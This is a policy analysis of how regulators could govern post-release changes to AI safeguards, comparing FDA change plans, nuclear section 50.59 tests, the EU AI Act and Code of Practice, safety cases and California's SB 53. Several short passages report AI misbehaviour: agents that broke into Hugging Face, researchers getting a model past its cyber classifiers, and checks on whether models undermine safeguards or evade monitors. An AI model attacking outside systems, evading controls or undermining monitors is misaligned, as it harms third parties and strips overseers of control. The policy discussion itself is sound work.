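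The *modification protocol* explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers where new data will come from, which parts of the model the company will retrain, what counts as a pass, and how users will hear about the update. The company has to set the pass mark before it sees the results and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The FDA also asks what the company will do if it uses the same test data several times, since developers gradually learn what is in it. Another of its questions, which applies directly to classifiers, is how the company will check that improving the model in one respect, such as by catching more disease, doesn't make it unacceptably worse in another, such as by raising more false alarms.

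In the *impact assessment*, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares a version of the device with each change against the unchanged device, then describes the cumulative effect of all the changes. This helps prevent the gradual drift seen with implanted heart devices.

Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company must follow it. If the company departs from it, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA could then seize the device or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new filing.

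Fibresolve shows how this works in practice. The program reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the maker, IMVARIA, developed under that plan. It adds a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the program uses the first version instead.

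The update had to meet the original accuracy targets and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version, a margin fixed in advance. Both versions analyzed scans from the same 300 patients. The new one correctly identified the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, compared with 34 before, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the 217 who didn't, compared with 188. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The plan therefore let IMVARIA release an update without proving it was better, as long as it was not much worse. Some of the study's authors work for IMVARIA.

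Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* puts the share much higher, at 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%, for 2024 alone. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why use was low. Some companies may not intend to change their products much, while others may be unable to describe the changes precisely enough two years ahead. The second explanation would cast more doubt on using change plans for frontier models.

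### Eight tests for nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets general limits that apply to any change the operator of a US nuclear plant wants to make, so the operator doesn't have to list its changes in advance. The limits are based on the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen, and the calculations showing that its safety systems could handle them. The report plays much the same role as a safety case.

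The rule is section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, and the government's online code publishes it as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may change the plant or its procedures without prior approval if the technical specifications in its license can stay as they are and the change passes eight tests. It must first obtain a license amendment if the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers;
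2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make it possible for safety equipment to malfunction with a new result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in;
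8. depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The operator must explain in writing why each change it makes on its own authority didn't need a license amendment, and must send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months. An AI regulator would want to hear about changes much sooner, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in five months.

Several of these tests would work quite well for AI. If a developer gives a chat model a terminal, for example, the model can damage a computer directly for the first time. That is a new type of accident, so the developer would need approval no matter how good its classifiers were.

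The last test may be the most useful for AI. It prevents an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favorable calculation, unless the new method gives essentially the same or more cautious results, or the NRC has approved it for that purpose. AI developers have no such constraint. Anthropic apparently measured its September and November reductions in cyber blocks differently, though there is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone.

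The NRC's present tests depend on what "minimal" means. When drafting them, the NRC's staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit, subject to a further cap for each type of accident. The NRC's advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified the 10%, even though the staff and the industry agreed on it.

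Small changes can also add up under the formula. Each is measured from the current value, so each can use up to a tenth of the remaining margin. Ten changes of the maximum size would leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original margin. The plant would never cross the limit, but the NRC would not have approved any of the changes in advance.

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed giving operators more freedom. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that operators could use estimates of overall risk, such as the expected frequency of core damage, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without approval if the NRC had approved their program for validating such methods. The agency's chairman hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Under a similar arrangement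 for AI, the regulator would approve a developer's testing program once, then leave the developer to run it. This would save a lot of time, but it would depend heavily on how well the program worked.

### Treating tightening and loosening differently

These arrangements mostly deal with how large a change is. Section 814.39(d) of the FDA's device regulations also takes into account whether a change makes a device safer. It lets device makers put certain safety improvements into effect before the FDA approves them. The maker must submit a supplement that explains the change and gives the date it takes effect, and the FDA reviews it afterwards.

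The short list of eligible changes includes stronger warnings, extra quality tests, and the removal of misleading or unsupported claims about what the device is for. Redesigning the device to make it safer is not on the list. A retrained classifier resembles a new design more than a new warning label, so an AI law would have to extend the principle rather than copy the list.

The treatment differs because a delay in blocking an attack usually does more harm than a delay in unblocking harmless requests. The second delay can also be serious, for instance when the blocked users are defenders trying to fix their own software.

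However, a developer that can tighten a safeguard in an hour but needs a month to loosen it will hesitate to tighten it. On June 30, Anthropic accepted a classifier that wrongly flagged a lot of ordinary programming, because it expected to refine the classifier within weeks. If it had needed permission to do that, it might have insisted on a weaker classifier from the start. A simple remedy would be to let a developer return to the last approved setting without a new review, unless the regulator had since decided that setting was unsafe. This would help when a precaution turns out to be unnecessary, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic with the Amazon technique, because the old classifier had failed.

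### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act contains a version of the change plan for high-risk AI systems, such as software that diagnoses patients or screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment.

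Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, Article 43(4) explicitly excludes changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in its technical documentation. Article 3(23) suggests that planned updates made by hand can be excluded too, but it is less clear how much detail the provider must give about them.

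The EU's approach is weaker than the FDA's in one respect. Providers of many high-risk systems outside medicine do their own conformity assessments, so a plan can take effect without the agreement of any official or outside certifier.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models like Claude.

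The separation makes it hard for a company that builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model to plan for changes made by the model's developer. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the developer may retrain the model, so that a medical product behaves differently even though the hospital using it has done nothing.

### One classifier under four rules

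These rules can treat the same change differently. Suppose attackers send a model 10,000 harmful requests a month, and a classifier blocks 99% of them, so 100 get through. The developer then loosens the classifier so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests. It now blocks 98% of the harmful ones, and 200 get through.

If the share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks falls from 99% to 98%, a developer and a critic can both describe the change truthfully, one as a drop of one percentage point and the other as a doubling of the harmful requests that succeed.

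Under an FDA-style change plan, whether the new classifier passes depends on how the plan expresses the pass mark. With a margin of 10 percentage points, like Fibresolve's, it passes easily. So would a classifier that blocked only 89% and let through 1,100 harmful requests, 11 times as many as the original. If the plan requires the classifier to block at least 98%, the new version just passes. If the plan allows at most 20% more harmful requests through than the original did, the limit is 120 and the new version fails.

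Even a doubling in the frequency of an accident can count as minimal under the nuclear tests, because the staff's 10% formula allows an increase of up to 10% of the margin between the current figure and an absolute limit. The same formula can be applied to the number of successful harmful requests. If that number is now 100 a month and the regulator tolerates at most 1,000, the margin is 900 and the number may rise by 90, to 190. The change to 200 narrowly fails, but it would pass if the limit were 1,100 or more.

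Under the device rule on safety improvements, the developer must wait for approval because it is weakening a safeguard, whether the blocking rate falls to 98% or to 50%. If lawmakers had extended the rule to classifiers, the developer could raise the rate from 98% to 99% without waiting.

If the classifier belonged to a high-risk system in the EU, the provider would not need a new assessment as long as it had planned this loosening in the original one. Otherwise, it would need one if the change affected the system's compliance, for example because the provider had relied on the 99% figure to show that the system was robust enough.

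The number of requests that get through is a better guide to harm than the number blocked. But the significance of a doubling from 100 to 200 depends on what the requests are for. Another 100 explanations of well-known software bugs may do almost no damage, whereas a single usable recipe for a dangerous virus could be a catastrophe. If the requests were for such recipes, even the original 100 were too many. A good plan would therefore set separate limits for each kind of harm. It would cap both the absolute number that get through and the increase over the original classifier, so that a developer starting far below the absolute cap couldn't go all the way up to it in one update.

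The developer also needs enough tests to tell 98% from 99%. With 500 harmful test requests, the old classifier would miss 5 on average and the new one 10, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. With 5,000, the averages would be 50 and 100, and chance would rarely produce or hide a difference that large.

### Whether frontier developers can plan ahead

A change plan works only if the developer can foresee its changes and has a test for them that the regulator trusts. IMVARIA met both conditions. It knew it wanted to add three facts about each patient, and it could test the result on 300 people whose diagnoses specialists had already settled, nearly always with the help of tissue samples.

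Developers of frontier models are in a much worse position. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. There also isn't always a right answer to test against. Evaluators then have to argue that a system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have had a proper safety assessment.

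The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, recommended that developers document and share their "planned and foreseeable modifications". The institute also warned that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, while these AI models are general-purpose and their abilities can jump unpredictably. A developer may know months ahead that it will train a new model without knowing what the model will be able to do, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about the risk from seeing "a new model" listed in a change plan.

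Defenders of change plans can reply that most updates don't involve a new model. A classifier has a much narrower job, separating requests the developer allows from those it doesn't. Experts can label a large set of requests in advance, and anyone with access can count the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's biology update in August fits this description well.

Changes to system prompts are harder to agree on in advance. A plan could freely allow trivial edits, such as a change in the tone of the model's greetings. But Lee and colleagues list prompting among the things that can qualitatively change a model's behavior. A plan would have to separate harmless edits from those that remove a restriction, and even then the developer should test the edited prompt with the model before release.

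Classifiers are harder to test than software that diagnoses lung disease, because attackers adapt. A set of attacks collected in June will not include a trick that someone invents in October. If a developer also retrains its classifier several times against the same set, the classifier will get good at handling that set in particular. The protocol would therefore have to include fresh attempts by outside testers each time, with a minimum number of hours and a rule for what counts as a failure. This test is less exact than counting correct diagnoses, but it is much better than a statement that the safeguards are as robust as before.

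How good a classifier needs to be also depends on the model behind it. Letting through 2% of hacking requests may be acceptable if the model can barely help with hacking, but reckless if it can break into a bank's computer systems. A plan agreed for one model should therefore lapse when the developer replaces that model, unless the regulator renews the plan.

A change plan of this kind would have covered Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier on August 7. It would have covered Opus 5, the stronger fallback model introduced at the same time, only if the plan had named that model and Anthropic had tested it in advance. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were new models and would have needed a new review, as would the permission to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have planned to end its 30-day retention of traffic once the replacement was ready, but it exempted eligible customers before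 then. A change plan would probably have spared Anthropic one of the four filings that a strict rule would have required between June and November.

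## The case for holding developers to the safety argument

A change plan covers only the changes a developer can foresee, and developers of frontier models can't foresee many. Some people would therefore hold developers instead to the reason for considering the system safe. A developer could then change anything while that reason still held, but would have to reassess the system once it didn't.

How much a developer can change depends on why it said its model was safe. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because the model lacks the biology knowledge to help anyone make a weapon. The developer can loosen its biology filters freely, because the argument never relied on them. If it trains the model further on virology papers, though, it has to check the claim again. Another developer might admit that its model could give dangerous answers and rely on a classifier to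 block them. If that developer loosens the classifier, it has to reconsider whether the model is safe to release.

Holding developers to the safety argument also covers cases where the developer has changed nothing. In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities a few days after its release, when its cyber safeguards were still the ones Anthropic had presented. A rule about changes would not have applied. But if Anthropic's case for releasing the model relied on the classifiers blocking such requests, the finding weakened that case, and Anthropic would have had to reassess it.

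### The four parts of a safety case

The standard way to write down such a reason is a safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and many other industries have since adopted them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

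- The *objectives* define what counts as safe enough. One example is a chance below 1 in 10 million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The *argument* breaks the objectives down into smaller claims that together imply them.
- The *evidence* supports those claims. It can include test results, expert judgment and mathematical models.
- The *scope* sets out the conditions under which the argument is valid.

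The scope of a safety case largely determines what the developer may change later. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the system, its safeguards and its users, and to specify which changes the case already covers and which would need an updated case. It should also state the assumptions, such as that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, and can include an expiry date. In their sketch of a case for a current model, the developer leaves a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and software tools. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

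A safety argument with a narrow scope is easier to defend but needs frequent updates. Broadening the scope gives the developer more room to make changes, but the argument is then hard to support for a general-purpose model, because nobody can test everything that millions of users might do with it.

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to be based on models being incapable of causing a catastrophe, and later ones to rely more on safeguards. Fable 5 is probably already too capable in cybersecurity for the first kind of argument, because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Any argument for releasing it therefore has to rely heavily on its safeguards. Under this view, the developer of such a model has much less freedom than it first seems. It can replace a classifier only with something that protects about as well, unless it can find a different argument.

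### Keeping the argument up to date

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers keep a safety case up to date. If the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate after release. The developer should also update the case after a new jailbreak or a significant upgrade.

Lee and colleagues developed this into a pattern for systems that keep changing. Each claim applies to a particular version, in the form "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports it with proof that it followed its procedure for changes, a comparison with the previous version, and ongoing measurements called safety performance indicators, for which it sets acceptable limits in advance. For example, a developer could test its classifier against new attacks every week and set an alert at 1.5% getting through. If 2% got through,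 the claim would lose its support, even if the classifier was unchanged and attackers had simply learned a new technique.

Their comparison with the previous version is flawed because it requires "no statistically significant degradation", which is easiest to achieve with a small test. With only 500 test attacks, failures could double and the developer could still report no significant degradation. A margin fixed in advance, like the one for Fibresolve, would be better. Lee and colleagues do use one elsewhere, in a case study of software that helps a government assess bids for contracts.

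*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp is considering letting a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 write software for the robots. The safety case is meant to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, including any updates. But the evidence that code review will catch harmful code applies only to a specified combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code, but it can't add code to the product until it has passed the tests again. The company can therefore try a new version immediately without relying on it.

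The team also had trouble reusing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model. That case assumed Google's internal oversight, which customers don't get when they buy access to the model. It also dealt with harm that reviewers put at over $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp considered $10 million in harm unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues concluded that developers should give customers safety evidence "tied to an identified configuration so integrators can manage change". Integrators are the companies that build the model into their own products.

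This exercise shows why a developer that is free to change its configuration still has to keep track of it. Without knowing which configuration a test result came from, nobody can tell whether the result still supports the safety argument. The exercise doesn't show that the method would make a real factory safer, because a small team did it over 12 weeks and most of the evidence for RobotCorp's controls didn't exist yet.

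### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to putting this view into law. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has refused. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most advanced models.

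A signatory has to prepare a Model Report before it puts such a model on the market. The full text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the report to include:

- the versions of the model on offer, and how their risks and safeguards differ (Measure 7.1);
- how the developer intends the model to behave, including its system prompt (also 7.1);
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (7.2);
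- all the safety measures in place, how they meet the Code's requirements, and their limitations (7.3).

The conditions in Measure 7.2 serve the same purpose as the scope of a safety case. The developer must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any new or materially changed safeguards. This outline is a rough change plan, but no official has to accept it.

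Under the Code, versions with different safeguards can count as the same model. Anthropic would therefore have to assess Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together and explain how they differ. This avoids the problem with a license that applies only to the underlying model.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include a condition the developer listed coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities (perhaps from further training, extra tools or more computing power), and a serious incident or near miss. Loosening a safeguard isn't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive. A developer that justified a release by pointing to its classifier would struggle to argue that weakening it substantially didn't materially undermine that justification.

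If the developer's own deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most tests of these risks, so preparing to loosen safeguards significantly could easily take a month. The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

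The AI Office may not know about the change when it takes effect. Under Measure 7.7, the developer has five business days from its own internal sign-off to submit the updated report. It can delay by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report immediately. The interim report must contain the new justification but can leave out the description of the safeguards. For about three weeks, officials could therefore have a developer's reasons for thinking its new classifier is good enough, but no description of how the classifier works.

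The developer must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the new model must not make any materially different disaster scenario foreseeable. It must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases. It must also have no known differences from the earlier model, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

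A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. Fable 5.1 would qualify only if it was barely more capable than Fable 5 in the relevant areas. A classifier update on an unchanged model could qualify more easily, because the underlying capabilities would be the same. Whether it qualified would depend on whether the developer thought the looser classifier materially increased the risk. The developer makes that judgment itself, though it has to allow a margin for uncertainty.

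### What the Commission can do

The Code is one voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they have met their binding duties under the AI Act. Those duties are to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that signing the Code brings a presumption of conformity with the Act, but Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Code itself that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office can't punish a signatory simply for skipping an update under Measure 7.6, but the company would have to show that it had met its legal duties some other way.

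The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that models already on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, but Fable 5 is too recent to qualify for that deadline.

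Article 93 also lets the AI Office start a formal dialogue with the developer before ordering measures. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behavior.

Such a decision could have been much clearer than Lutnick's June 30 letter. Anthropic could have offered to pass the kind of tests a change plan would contain. Once the Commission had made that offer binding, Anthropic could have changed the classifier as often as it liked, and both sides would have known what counted as a breach. But the procedure starts only when the Commission already has a serious concern, so it isn't a routine step in releasing a model.

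The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, order or binding commitment under these powers by early December 2026. This fits the approach it set out beforehand in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), where the AI Office called technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserved its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Those dialogues had been running for a year. They may well lead companies to fix problems quickly and quietly, but outsiders can't see what a company agreed to do or whether it did it.

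The precedent from social media is mixed. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large platforms, but issued no fines in the first year. It also had more staff for overseeing platforms than it has for AI. Christoph says the unit that oversees the most advanced AI models is small, and that there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators.

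### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has started to use safety cases in its own decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in closed-off environments, then has its employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

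Many of these changes were prompted by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on closed-off environments alone to contain its most capable models. It cut training off from the live internet and extended its monitoring to most uses of its frontier models. This is how the approach should work when events disprove an assumption, although OpenAI learned this only after its agents had attacked another company.

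Reviews between stages are less useful for changes after release, because a model already on sale has no next stage to reach. They wouldn't catch a filter that OpenAI loosened three months later. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model passes. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of its reasoning, under agreements it signed on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will check several claims that a safety case might depend on, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine its safeguards during internal use and that monitors would detect the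 reasoning behind such an attempt.

### Who decides when the argument has failed

The main weakness of this view is that the developer both writes the safety argument and judges whether it still holds. A vague argument is very hard to disprove. A developer that justifies a release by saying its safeguards are "robust" can say the same about almost any later version. Developers can also be vague about when they will review the argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and recommends more detail on what would make an update necessary.

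Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI already risk becoming "paper safety", paperwork that approves whatever the developer wanted to do. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. Many AI safety cases instead rest mainly on the developer testing a finished model and finding nothing alarming. Barrett and colleagues add that companies increasingly use AI to write such documents, so a long and coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone at the company understands it.

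The Code limits the developer's discretion. As CSET explains, the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to change the limit just before a release. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the developer has *reasonable* grounds to think its justification has failed, so the AI Office can later disagree with the developer's judgment. The developer must also keep records of its safeguards and important risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. People working with a developer can report violations to the AI Office securely, and companies that build on its models have their own channel for complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

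These checks work best once somebody suspects a problem, but an official who doesn't know that a classifier changed has no particular reason to ask about it. The Code requires a log of changes to the *Model Report*. If the developer decides that loosening a filter was immaterial, it doesn't update the report, and the log has no entry until the next scheduled update. This makes the decisions that most need checking the easiest to miss. A better rule would require a short entry for every change that loosens a safeguard, explaining why the safety argument still holds. Nuclear plant operators already have to record such reasons when they make a change without seeking approval first.

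Outside evaluators have limits too. Under the Code, the developer chooses them, and it can proceed without any if it looks early for qualified ones and finds none. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms give an honest report reasonably good protection, but they don't address changes OpenAI makes after Apollo leaves.

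### The argument for Fable 5

Suppose Anthropic had justified releasing Fable 5 with four claims. The classifiers stop nearly all harmful requests in cybersecurity and biology. Blocked requests go to an older model that gives attackers little they don't already have. Stored traffic lets Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests. Together, these measures keep the risk acceptably low.

Whether the Amazon finding undermined this argument depends on what "harmful" means. If it includes looking for vulnerabilities in someone's code, the classifiers partly failed. If it means help that attackers can't get elsewhere, Anthropic could reply that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. A regulator would need to define "harmful" before the release, because afterwards each side will prefer the definition that suits it.

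The biology update of August 7 affected two of the claims. Anthropic's check of the retrained classifier was the right kind of evidence, but the company published no figures on how much got past the classifier. The claim about blocked requests also needed new support because of the switch to a stronger fallback model. If Anthropic considered these changes material, it would have had to finish its reassessment before August 7. Even then, the AI Office might not have received the full report until August 28, four days before Fable 5.1 replaced the product.

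The exemption from data retention is the clearest case. Anthropic changed neither the model nor the classifiers, but it stopped storing eligible customers' traffic, which one claim depended on. It might have had a good justification, for example that it knows who these business customers are and that the classifiers still run. Under this view, it would have had to write down and support that justification before offering the exemption.

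Anthropic changed the safety argument itself when it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in September. It could no longer claim to block that work, so it would need to argue that finding vulnerabilities is acceptable as long as the model doesn't write exploits for them. Its tests from June would support this only a little. They showed that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but not that Fable 5.1, a newer and stronger model, would find nothing those models miss.

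Anthropic would have had to reassess about as often as under a strict rule, but it would have done the work itself, without waiting for permission. That is much faster and would have spared biologists months with a weaker model. It also leaves the public depending on Anthropic's judgment unless someone at the AI Office reads the reports promptly and is willing to disagree.

The published text of Lutnick's June 30 decision doesn't include the reasoning behind it, so nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the September changes undermined that reasoning.

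## The case for holding developers to their published word

A published promise at least gives outsiders something to compare with what a developer does. State law in the US currently relies on that comparison. It lets developers write their own safety rules, requires them to follow those rules, and forbids them to mislead the public about the most serious risks. It doesn't require an official to approve a model, a classifier or a change to either.

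On this view, Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's classifiers as often as it liked, provided it followed its own rules and described its safeguards truthfully. The classifier Commerce saw on June 30 would matter only if Anthropic had publicly committed to keeping it.

### "Trust but verify"

California arrived at this approach after rejecting a stricter one. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener with harsher penalties, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed the principle of "trust but verify". Jackson (2025) explains in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that the experts wanted outside evaluations because developers don't always volunteer information about their safety practices, pre-release tests or the effects of their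 models after release. They also warned against rules so burdensome that they would curb innovation.

Wiener followed their advice in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI had lobbied against it, saying they preferred federal rules, while Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

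*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest defense of SB 53 so far. It argues that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law lets them decide how to manage the risks but requires them to disclose the basis for their decisions. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators will know more when they write the next law. The study calls SB 53 a first step. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study and co-led the 2025 expert report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

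The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which takes a free-market view, similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Such a law is also relatively easy to enforce. To prove that a company broke its own rule, a regulator needs only the rule and the facts, but proving that a classifier is unsafe requires first establishing how much risk is acceptable, which experts disagree about. The company's own engineers wrote the rule, so the company can hardly complain that it is technically unsound or impossible to follow. The law also protects careful companies from rivals that make the same promises and ignore them.

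### SB 53 by provision

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows how much depends on the term *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the same scale as in the July FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The model must contribute to that harm in one of three ways:

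- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

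A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to serious incidents, among other things. The act doesn't set a minimum for any of these, so a company has to explain its approach to safeguards but could adopt a weak one.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The developer can apparently start using a weaker rule immediately and tell the public a month later, although a court might hold that the new rule doesn't apply until it is published.

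The developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough.

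The act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to require a new report. A company could define the term by the amount of additional training, for example, and leave out filters, tools and system prompts. It could also argue that a classifier is a separate model, so replacing one doesn't modify the frontier model.

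A Google update shows why such a definition matters. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that on February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think already ran on this newer model. But if Google's account is right, a change in configuration alone more than doubled the score.

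SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law.

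A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a month of ignoring the framework might be one violation or 30. For comparison, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

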